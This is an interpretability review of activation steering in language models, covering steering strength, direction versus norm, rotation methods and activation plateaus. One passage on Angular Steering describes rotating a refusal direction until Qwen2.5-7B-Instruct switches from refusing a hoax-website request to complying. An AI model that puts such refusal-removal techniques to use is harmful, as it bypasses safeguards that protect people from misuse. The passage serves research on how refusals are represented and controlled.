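An activation's norm affects how much steering strength is needed to turn it by a given angle, but raising the strength doesn't simply produce more of the same behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model with no layers and no normalisation. The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. The paper assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector v is the usual difference in means between contexts that show a concept and contexts that don't. In the paper's notation, the strength α multiplies v itself rather than a unit vector.

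Steering adds αWv to the logits. A logit is a log probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. The entry of Wv for token z is therefore, up to another shared constant, the average log probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Call this difference M(z). The steered probabilities are then

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

and taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

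d ln p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − (the average of M under p_α)

As α grows, probability moves to tokens with a high M, and the average M rises. Each token gains probability only while its M is above the average, and loses probability once the average exceeds its M. Here is an invented case with three tokens.

| α | Token A (M = 0) | Token B (M = 1) | Token C (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
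| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Token B peaks near α = 1 and then fades, even though it fits the concept better than token A does. Very strong steering leaves only the tokens with the highest M, which is one way text becomes repetitive. The peak's position also depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

The theory also predicts how steering changes cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the token that actually comes next. For small α, cross-entropy rises by ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. This is the same quadratic formula as for KL divergence, because for a perfectly trained model the rise in cross-entropy equals the average KL divergence. In the example, the variance of M is 0.44, so the predicted rise is 0.22α². Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily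 degrades overall performance. That follows only if training was perfect, since steering could help a model with text that it predicts badly.

They tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters. As the steering strength α increased, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy increased as α moved away from 0 in either direction. The share of answers that another language model judged to show the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions were partly due to strengths at which punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

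The norm of h appears nowhere in the simplified model, where the same vector shifts the logits equally whether h is long or short. In a real transformer the norm matters because of normalisation. If R(α) stands for everything that later layers change in response to the steering, the final logits are

Norm(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

Each later layer receives a normalised input, so its output is bounded, and R(α) therefore stays bounded too. As α grows, the steering term outweighs h and R(α), and the logits approach Norm(v)Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt. A larger activation norm only raises the steering strength at which this happens. In the experiments, cross-entropy did level off at large strengths. At a multiplier of 200, steering towards "math" put words such as "algebra" and "Pythagorean" among the ten most likely next tokens.

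### Setting the strength by the norm

If a steering vector's effect depends on its size relative to the activation, researchers should set that ratio directly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this by scaling the added vector to a fraction of each activation's norm, on the grounds that one fixed strength would be negligible at some layers and overwhelming at others. It tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on three models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) instead measures the vector against the layer's average norm, which is simpler but lets the ratio vary from token to token.

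*FearCaut-Qwen* argues against measuring steering strength in units of the activation norm. In its model, the difference between the average activations of two classes of input had a length of 33 to 59, about a seventh of the norm. A dose of 1, meaning one full norm, would have pushed activations about seven times further than any contrast in the data. *FearCaut-Qwen* predicts that this would produce gibberish, so it measures strength in multiples of the natural difference between classes. The objection is partly about the range of doses, since a dose of 0.14 would have been the same edit as one natural difference. But the norm doesn't measure how far ordinary text moves activations along a given direction. It would be better to report strength in both units.

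Raj's experiments, which cover seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, give the best evidence that dose predicts damage. Raj first chose strengths that passed a capability test, with a tolerance of three percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. He then measured how well the steered models predicted Wikipedia text. The increase in loss had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the relative dose. But dose didn't explain the behavioural effect. Across all the strengths he selected, the steering vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length hardly moved it. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the same dose does the same damage to every model, and Raj concludes that each model still needs its own tuning.

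### Equal doses can have unequal effects

Several results show that equal doses don't produce equal effects. Raj applied a dose of 0.20, which turns the activation by about 11 degrees, at seven depths in each model, and measured how much the model's other behaviours changed when it was steered for one. The average change varied by layer, and was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

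Wu and colleagues found a similar problem across models. They used a dose of 1 at two-thirds of the depth in five Qwen3 models, and counted a concept as a success if its vector favoured the right word, a control vector did the reverse and random vectors did neither. The success rates, in order of model size, were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Part of the spread may be noise, because the set of concepts was small. Some of the models were also probably past their peak, because a dose of 1 is large and the study found that the effect peaks at low to intermediate doses and then declines. When they chose the layer and dose for each model on one set of concepts and tested them on another, the success rates rose to between 0.71 and 1.00.

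In *Look Before You Steer*, a larger activation norm didn't protect the 2-billion-parameter model. Steering at layer 24 produced incoherent text, which the paper attributes to the larger norm there. Because steering strength was scaled with the activation norm, the added vectors were about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22. But the activations were also about 2.5 times as long, so the relative dose (the vector's length divided by the activation norm) was the same and can't account for the result. The paper also suggests that steering does more damage close to the output, which fits better. Layer 24 is 92% of the way through the model, so few layers remain to absorb the change.

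Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested length separately from angle by steering seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters at three-quarters of their depth. They rotated every activation to a chosen cosine similarity with the concept direction, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. For strong steering, at a cosine similarity of 0.7, raising the factor from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the intended effect (truthfulness, sentiment or lack of toxicity) stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the length factors. Lengthening the activation reduced the damage even though it made the edit larger. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept, rotation alone changes it by 0.76 times its original norm, and rotation with lengthening changes it by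 0.85 times.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so the concept doesn't crowd out other information. This is hard to reconcile with a pre-norm model, where the next layer receives the same input whatever factor the activation is scaled by. A simpler possibility is that the later layers respond badly to the unusual direction, and lengthening the activation makes their output relatively smaller. Nobody has tested this yet. The best factor might also be above 1.2, the largest that Aparin and Gaintseva tried.

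The extra length helped whoever was steering the model, because it preserved fluency without weakening the steering. But when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same fixed vector to every token, restoring the original norm afterwards made little difference to the results. Adding a fixed vector turns some tokens much further than others, whereas the rotation brought every token to the same angle. The benefit of extra length may therefore depend on how the turning varies across tokens.

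## At equal size, does changing the direction do more than changing the length?

In most of the models tested, rotating an activation disturbs the output far more than stretching or shrinking it by the same distance. But the only direct comparison covers a handful of small models, and one of them showed the opposite. In larger models, the evidence that direction matters more is strong but less direct. Length still affects fluency when steering is very strong.

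### Matching a rotation to a rescaling

The size of a change is the distance between the original activation x and the changed one. Multiplying x by a factor a moves it by |a − 1| ‖x‖. Rotating x by an angle θ keeps its norm and moves it by 2‖x‖ sin(θ/2), the straight line between two points on a circle. Setting both distances equal to δ gives

a = 1 ± δ / ‖x‖

θ = 2 arcsin(δ / (2‖x‖))

For an activation of norm 50, a fair test at size 10 compares lengthening or shortening it by 20% with rotating it by about 11.5 degrees. A 45-degree rotation would move the same activation by about 38, almost four times as far.

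Rotating an activation should matter more than lengthening it, because lengthening acts only by making later updates relatively smaller. If the next layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of norm 50, the activation turns by 11.3 degrees. If the activation is first lengthened to norm 60, the same update turns it by 9.5 degrees. The lengthening therefore changes the resulting direction by less than 2 degrees, while a rotation of the same size immediately changes it by 11.5 degrees.

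### The Pythia experiments

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) made this comparison in Pythia, a family of small research models. Their main model has 410 million parameters and 24 layers. They perturbed every token's activation at each of layers 8 to 15, where norms are typically 15 to 25. They rotated activations in random directions, and rescaled them by lengthening or shortening them at random.

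The study measured the rise in cross-entropy loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences. It also tested subject-verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", by checking whether the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Without perturbation, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

| Size of change | Rise in loss: rescaling | Rise in loss: rotation | Agreement: rescaling | Agreement: rotation |
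|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At size 1, which is a rotation of about 3 degrees for a norm of 20, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling. This ratio is imprecise because rescaling raised the loss by only 0.009, and moving that figure by two standard errors either way gives ratios from about 28 to 74. The ratio falls to 2.2 at size 10, partly because rotation can do little further damage by then. The loss has reached 11.2, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens.

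The rotations and rescalings are also equal in size only where they are applied. With changes of size 5, rotated activations were 36 away from their original values by layer 15, while rescaled activations were 13 away. Eight independent changes of size 5 would add up to about 14 if the layers passed them along unchanged, so the layers seem to have amplified the rotations but not the rescalings. This amplification is a large part of what makes a model sensitive to direction, though it could also be considered a flaw in the comparison.

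On agreement, by contrast, rescaling did much more harm than rotation. Vardhan and Teja propose that direction controls which tokens attend to which, while length carries information about a word's place in the sentence's grammatical structure. As evidence, they copied attention outputs from a clean run into the perturbed model, which removed 28% of the loss caused by rotation and 15% of that caused by rescaling. Copying the outputs of the normalisation steps instead removed 14% and 30%, respectively.

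The evidence for the grammatical part of this explanation is weak. The correlation between a token's norm and its depth in the sentence's parse tree was 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. The random choice between lengthening and shortening might also have contributed. If the two sentences of a pair received opposite changes, the model could score the wrong one higher for reasons unrelated to grammar. Testing lengthening and shortening separately would show whether the random choice mattered.

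### How far the Pythia result carries

The experiments used only five random seeds, but the results varied little between them. Each seed produces new perturbations for the same model and text, so more seeds would make the numbers more precise but wouldn't show whether they hold for other models or text. With 200 sentence pairs, the sampling error on an accuracy near 70% is about 3 percentage points, much less than the 19-point gap at size 5.

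The choice of models is the bigger weakness, since none has more than 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, the loss ratio at size 2 was 56.8, compared with 23.2 in the smaller model. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models. But the ratio is highest when the change is small relative to the activation, so longer activations alone could explain the larger model's higher ratio.

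OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, had a similar loss ratio of 32.7. But the explanation was less well supported there, because copying clean attention outputs helped more against rescaling than against rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation, so even the loss result reversed.

Vardhan and Teja suspect the type of normalisation. TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, while Pythia and OPT use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. Both types discard the length of their input, so it isn't obvious why this difference would matter, and with only one RMSNorm model, its effect can't be separated from that of other differences between the models. Another possibility is that a change of size 2 was much larger relative to TinyLlama's activations than to the other models'. Shrinking an activation almost to zero would erase most of what the earlier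 layers added. Whatever its cause, the reversal makes the results hard to generalise, because the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models used in most steering research also have RMSNorm.

### Edits to direction or length in larger models

In experiments on larger models with RMSNorm, changing the direction has mostly done more than changing the length, but the edits were not matched in size. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as which month comes four months after March. For each answer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then replaced either the direction or the length of an activation with the average for a different answer, keeping the other property unchanged.

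Changing only the direction shifted the model's preference towards the other month in roughly the last third of the layers, while changing only the norm did not shift it in any layer. But the norms for different months may be nearly the same, in which case the norm edit was far smaller than the direction edit.

Direction-only edits also failed at every layer when Haim and McNamee applied them to the month named in the question. Adding a steering vector there worked in the first two-thirds of the model. They conclude that direction controls predictions only in late layers. The experiment may not support that conclusion, because the edit replaces the token's entire direction with an average, which also removes any other information the direction carried.

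They also suggest why changing the length of the last activation can't change the model's top choice: doing so multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which changes only the model's confidence. In these three models, it doesn't change the confidence either, because a final normalisation removes the activation's length before the readout.

Guda kept the activation's length fixed and found that the choice of directions matters a great deal. In ten models, at about 70% of their depth, Guda rotated the activation within the few directions along which prompts differ most, at every generated token. This changed the first token in 64% of open-ended prompts. When the rotation instead acted on 12 random dimensions, the text matched the original for about 23 tokens on average. The high-variance directions probably account for more of the activation's length, so rotating within them was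 probably also a larger edit.

Ordinary typing errors rotate activations much more than the smallest perturbations in these studies do. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters in 100 prompts with their neighbours on the keyboard. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation at the misspelt token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with almost no change in norm. By the formula above, this moves the activation by 0.73 to 0.94 times its norm.

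For comparison, the final activations of two unrelated prompts were 34.6 degrees apart in Llama. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the typo's effect, because a typo changes the token itself, while the final token is the same in every prompt. The disturbance also fades to under 15% of its original angle within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the last activation by only 4.7 degrees, while changing the question mark at the end to a slash turned it by 26.4 degrees. A large rotation at one token can therefore have little effect on later tokens, whereas the much smaller rotations in Pythia were applied to every token at eight consecutive layers.

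### Concepts survive the removal of length

Before steering with a concept, Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether information about it is in the activation's direction or its norm. Their four datasets cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). For each of their seven models, they trained one linear probe on the raw activation x, one on its direction x / ‖x‖, and one on its norm ‖x‖ alone.

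| Model and dataset | Raw | Normalised | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, CivilComments | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, normalising the activations changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. The first result is more convincing, because the norm-only probes were at a disadvantage with just one number to work from. Vardhan and Teja also found that removing length made little difference for parts of speech in Pythia, where a probe scored 82.3% with the full activation and 81.6% with its direction alone.

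### Steering by rotation

If concepts are encoded in direction, it makes sense to steer by rotating activations. Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, rotates the part of an activation that lies in a fixed plane and leaves the rest unchanged. To steer refusal, they get many candidate directions by comparing activations on 416 harmful and 512 harmless requests at two points in every layer. They keep the candidate most similar to the others and pair it with a second axis to form the plane. They apply the rotation to the normalised copy of the activation that a layer takes as input, so it doesn't directly change the residual stream.

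Changing the target angle in the plane adjusts the model's behaviour. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a hoax website, the model refused at 20 degrees, offered a fictional example at 100, and complied at 200. At 300 degrees, it called the request unethical and offered to help people recognise misinformation. An adaptive version of the method rotates only activations that already point towards the target behaviour.

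The rotation angle within the plane is larger than the angle by which the whole activation turns. Suppose an activation has a norm of 50 and its component in the plane has a length of 10. Rotating that component by 180 degrees moves the activation a distance of 20, which turns the whole activation by only about 23 degrees.

Spherical Steering, which Zejia You, Chunyuan Deng and Hanjie Chen introduced in 2026, rotates the whole activation towards the concept direction along the shortest arc. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), a gate allows the rotation only if the activation is sufficiently closer to the opposite direction than to the concept direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the gate's score as the probability of the opposite direction minus that of the concept direction. With the sharpness setting used there, a cosine similarity of −0.05 to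 the concept already gives a score of about 0.76, so the gate works almost like a switch.

Aparin and Gaintseva put several such methods into one notation. Let r be the norm of x, v̂ the unit concept direction, and c the cosine similarity between them. Let ŵ be the unit vector along the part of x at right angles to v̂, so that

x = r(c v̂ + √(1 − c²) ŵ)

Their six rules either apply one fixed strength to every token or bring every token to the same target cosine similarity, γ.

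| Rule | Steered activation | Keeps the norm | Same γ for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + αv̂ | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | r(x + αv̂) / ‖x + αv̂‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | x + α′v̂, with α′ = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c) | No | Yes |
| Spherical Steering | r(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) ŵ) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | r(cos θ′ v̂ + sin θ′ ŵ), with θ′ = max(θ − Δθ, 0) | Yes | No |
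| Spherical Steering with scaling | βr(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) ŵ) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

In the fixed-angle rule, θ is the activation's original angle to v̂ and Δθ is the amount of rotation. Their version of Spherical Steering has no gate.

### Why keeping the norm can hurt

Matched addition and Spherical Steering give an activation the same final direction, so comparing them isolates the effect of length. For example, if an activation of norm 50 is at right angles to the concept and the target γ is 0.7, matched addition adds a vector of length 49, which turns the activation by 44 degrees and raises its norm to 70. Spherical Steering turns it by the same angle but keeps its norm at 50.

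Aparin and Gaintseva found that the two rules did about equally well at mild strengths. At high strengths, Spherical Steering usually had much higher perplexity and scored lower on the MMLU knowledge test.

One possible reason is that, to add the concept without changing the norm, Spherical Steering shrinks the rest of the activation from 50 to about 36, whereas matched addition leaves it at 50. The next layer receives the same input either way, but under Spherical Steering everything the earlier layers wrote is 29% smaller relative to what later layers will add. This would give some support to Aparin and Gaintseva's idea that strong steering crowds out other information, though they didn't test this mechanism.

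The scaling experiment, in which a 20% larger norm cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, fits this account. For comparison, the table of full results gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model, averaged over models and datasets, and the task gain for plain Spherical Steering.

| Target γ | Norm × 0.9 | Norm unchanged | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 | Task gain, norm unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
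| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 points |

At γ = 0.7, the extra length lowers perplexity from 152 times the normal level to 84 times, but steering has already ruined the text by then. At γ = 0.3, where steering achieves most of its benefit, the extra length lowers perplexity by about 1%, and at γ = 0.1 it raises it slightly. The finding is useful evidence about how models work, but it gives little practical reason to lengthen activations, since nobody would choose to steer at 0.7.

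Renormalised addition and fixed-angle rotation both keep the norm, but at the same high average γ, perplexity was far higher with fixed-angle rotation, so norm preservation alone doesn't explain which rules cause damage. Attention sinks may be part of the reason, although the experiments don't isolate their effect. Adding a vector of length 49 turns a sink activation of norm 2,000 by at most 1.4 degrees, while fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other token's activation.

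A model's response to a rotation depends on where the rest of the activation points, as well as on the angle to the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva held both the norm and the cosine similarity to the concept fixed and turned the remaining part, ŵ, by 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees). This raised perplexity by about a further 22%. Turning ŵ towards directions in which activations naturally vary a lot did more harm than turning it in random directions, though each average covers only two to four test cases.

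These results are evidence against strict norm preservation only when steering is strong and affects every token. In safety steering, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that a norm-preserving rotation defended against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update, and that both barely moved most harmless prompts.

A gate like the one in You and colleagues' method could likewise avoid much of the damage by leaving many tokens unchanged, but it also makes fair comparisons harder. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* matched a gated rotation to addition on neutral text, then found that the two no longer matched on the task itself because the gate opened by different amounts there.

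### Do activations lie on a thin shell?

High-dimensional geometry gives a more general reason to expect direction to matter more than length. If a vector has d independent, normally distributed entries with mean 0 and variance 1, its norm is close to √d for large d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. For d = 4,096, the norm is about 64, and the standard deviation is about 1.1% of that. Almost all such vectors therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin and differ much more in direction than in length. Guda argues that activations behave similarly and reports that they also lie in a thin shell. On this view, models have to encode nearly all information in the direction of their activations.

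Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements support this only for some models and tokens. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, at three-quarters of the model's depth, averaged over ten collections of text.

| Model | Last token of the prompt | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
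| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

At the last token of the prompt, activations in the Llama and Qwen models lie in a fairly thin shell, though it is several times thicker than the ideal 1.1%. In the idealised calculation, a spread of 8% corresponds to about 78 dimensions rather than thousands. Gemma's spread of 52.7% corresponds to two dimensions, so it has no shell. Its spread also depends heavily on the text, from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. When all prompt tokens are pooled, the shell disappears in every model, largely because attention sinks have very large norms.

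In most models, normalisation rescales only the copy of the residual stream that each layer reads, whereas Guda expects it to constrain the norm of the stream itself. Gemma 2 also normalises what each layer writes, which Aparin and Gaintseva suggest is the reason for its wide spread. This still wouldn't keep the stream's length constant, because each layer's output is added to a running total.

Gemma is a useful test because its activation norms vary enough that they could carry plenty of information. But a probe given only the norm scored between 47% and 52% on the four datasets, and removing the norm lowered the full probe's score by less than one percentage point. The evidence that direction matters more than norm therefore doesn't depend on activations lying in a thin shell, where their norms are nearly equal, at least for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

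## Why do small changes often leave the output unchanged?

When a researcher gradually increases a perturbation to an early activation, a language model's output often hardly changes at first, then changes abruptly. Researchers call the range of perturbation sizes before the jump an activation plateau. Plateaus seem to come mainly from the feedforward parts of the layers, which damp some changes and amplify others. The reason training produces this behavior is less clear. One theory is that models need it to clean up interference between concepts that share dimensions. Recent experiments provide some support for that theory but don't settle it.

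### The first measurements in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, first measured plateaus in GPT-2 Small. They took the activation near the start of the model at the last token of ten-token texts and rotated it in a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees.

That rotation is large. It moves an activation by 0.68 times its norm, or about 38 for a typical activation at this layer, while the activations of two unrelated texts are only about 40 to 50 apart. Vardhan and Teja clearly damaged Pythia with much smaller rotations, but they rotated every token's activation at eight layers, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel changed one token's activation at one layer.

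Every KL divergence curve starts out flat, so a flat start is weak evidence of a plateau. Stronger evidence comes from Heimersheim and Mendel's control, which started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. From those points, the output began to change straight away. They found the same contrast in the distance between late-layer activations, which has no built-in flat start. So the plateaus surround activations that text produces, rather than all points with similar statistics.

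Their second finding has held up less well. Pushing an activation towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than pushing it in a random direction. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to meaningful directions. Heimersheim lost confidence in this interpretation after he and Lee found that pushing towards another activation also removes part of the original one.

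The word "plateau" also overstates the flatness, since the typical curve slopes gently before it steepens. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that the distance between late-layer activations grows linearly before the jump, with a slope that varies from case to case.

### Stable regions and their boundaries

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations from one prompt to another instead of in random directions. If A and B are the activations at the last tokens of two prompts after the first layer, they replaced A with A + α(B − A) and raised α from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. They then measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved:

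d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F stands for the remaining layers, which still process the earlier tokens of the first prompt. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair stayed low, jumped, then levelled off. For two prompts about a dusty book and a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them, while similar prompts share a region.

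This evidence is thin because it comes from only three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Dividing by d(1) also hides the total change in output, so a straight line could represent a tiny change or a large one.

The larger experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, and five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With random weights, the curves were nearly straight. They became steeper during training, and the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models also had steeper curves. Depth may explain part of that, because OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B, but it can't explain a difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers.

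Training could steepen the average curve by creating more regions or by sharpening existing boundaries. To check the second possibility, Janiak and colleagues mapped the model's outputs across the plane through three activations. Early in OLMo-7B's training, the outputs blended smoothly into one another. Later, the map split into distinct regions with increasingly sharp boundaries.

They saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the different result for Gemma may be due to the model version or the method.

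### Interference and the need for correction

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, the probe for an absent concept might give 0.05 instead of 0. One error of this size is harmless, but if each layer computes with noisy readings and passes its results on, the errors could build up over dozens of layers until they obscure the signal.

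Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out a version of this for simple networks. Let f_k(x) be 1 if concept k is present in the input x and 0 if it is absent, and let a(x) be the activation. They count the concepts as represented with interference ε if each one has a vector r_k for which

|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every input x

This is stricter than requiring that a probe can tell "present" from "absent". A probe can separate readings of 0.49 and 0.51, but a later layer can't make much use of such a small difference.

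Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that computes, for every pair of concepts, whether both are present, without needing a separate neuron for each pair. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the concepts and switches on when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives an approximate answer, provided few concepts are active at once. Error-correcting layers between the computing layers reduce the error from this approximation. With them, a deep network with d neurons per layer can carry out a computation with roughly d^1.5 operations per layer.

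The proof covers fully connected networks with yes-or-no concepts and describes what happens as the networks become very large. It shows that a network can compute this way with error correction, but not that a trained language model does, or that it would fail without correction.

### A threshold that removes noise

Two neurons are enough to correct one reading. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and replace a reading r with

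g(r) = ReLU(2r − 0.5) − ReLU(2r − 1.5)

In a residual stream, the layer would do this by adding g(r) − r along the concept's direction. Readings below 0.25 become 0, those above 0.75 become 1, and differences between readings in the middle double. The table shows the result when several layers apply this in sequence.

| Starting reading | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
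| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each layer widens the two flat ranges and steepens the boundary between them. After four layers, readings that start at 0.45 and 0.55 are as far apart as possible.

The direction of a perturbation matters too. Suppose the concepts are absent and, for simplicity, at right angles. A perturbation of length 0.6 along one concept gives a reading of 0.6, which one layer turns into 0.7. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over two concepts gives two readings of 0.42, which the layer turns into 0.35 each, for a combined length of 0.49. If the perturbation is spread evenly over 100 concepts, each reading is 0.06 and the layer removes them all. A steering vector aimed at one concept resembles the first case and a random vector resembles the last, so this kind of correction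 would protect a model much better against noise than against deliberate steering.

### Which parts of the model create plateaus

In 2025, researchers found the same gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They interpolated between texts that differed only in the last token. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary steeper, and early layers had a somewhat larger effect than late ones.

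Fixing every attention output at its average over the interpolation, so that it could no longer respond to the change, had little effect on the curves. Fixing the feedforward outputs in the same way removed the plateaus completely. The feedforward layers were also most sensitive to their inputs at the boundary, where more of their neurons switched on or off per unit of distance than elsewhere.

Normalisation was not essential to the plateaus. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, though a model trained without LayerNorm from the start might behave differently. Plateaus and a large activation norm are therefore separate kinds of protection against perturbation.

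These results fit a threshold like the one in the example, but they don't show whether it exists to correct interference. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, a reader argued that any accurate model should have plateaus, with or without superposition, because texts that differ in irrelevant ways produce slightly different activations but require similar predictions. Heimersheim agreed that plateaus can't establish superposition, but replied that something in the layers must still suppress the differences. That seems right, but it doesn't favor the interference theory over its rivals.

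### Are single concepts special?

Error correction in superposition makes a more specific prediction, which the two-concept example illustrates. A model should respond more strongly to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally long push along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with the rotation method described earlier. They modelled the response to a perturbation v as

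R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p)

The fᵢ are unit vectors along the special directions, wᵢ is the sensitivity to each direction, and F can be any function of the sum. The aim was to measure the exponent p.

For two perpendicular directions, let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the rotation angles at which each one alone reaches the threshold. Let s be the sine of the angle for a mixture in proportions cos φ and sin φ. The sum inside F has the same value, ξ, whenever the response reaches the threshold. The first direction alone therefore gives w₁ = ξ / (s₁‖x‖)^p, and the second gives the same with s₂. Putting both into the formula for the mixture cancels ξ and the norm:

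(s cos φ / s₁)^p + (s sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

This is an ellipse when p = 2, and it bulges outwards towards a rectangle as p increases. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, s is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either direction alone.

| p | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 3.4 | 15% |
| Approaching infinity | 41% |

With the two-neuron threshold above, changing the output by 0.7 would take about 17% more push along the mixture, which corresponds to a p of about 3.7.

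A quadratic response, with p = 2, can't make a model more sensitive to every concept direction than to their mixtures, even when there are no more concepts than dimensions. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 9 along one concept and 1 along another. Its sensitivity along an even mixture is 5, which is higher than along the second concept. If the two sensitivities are equal, the model is just as sensitive to every mixture as to either concept. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

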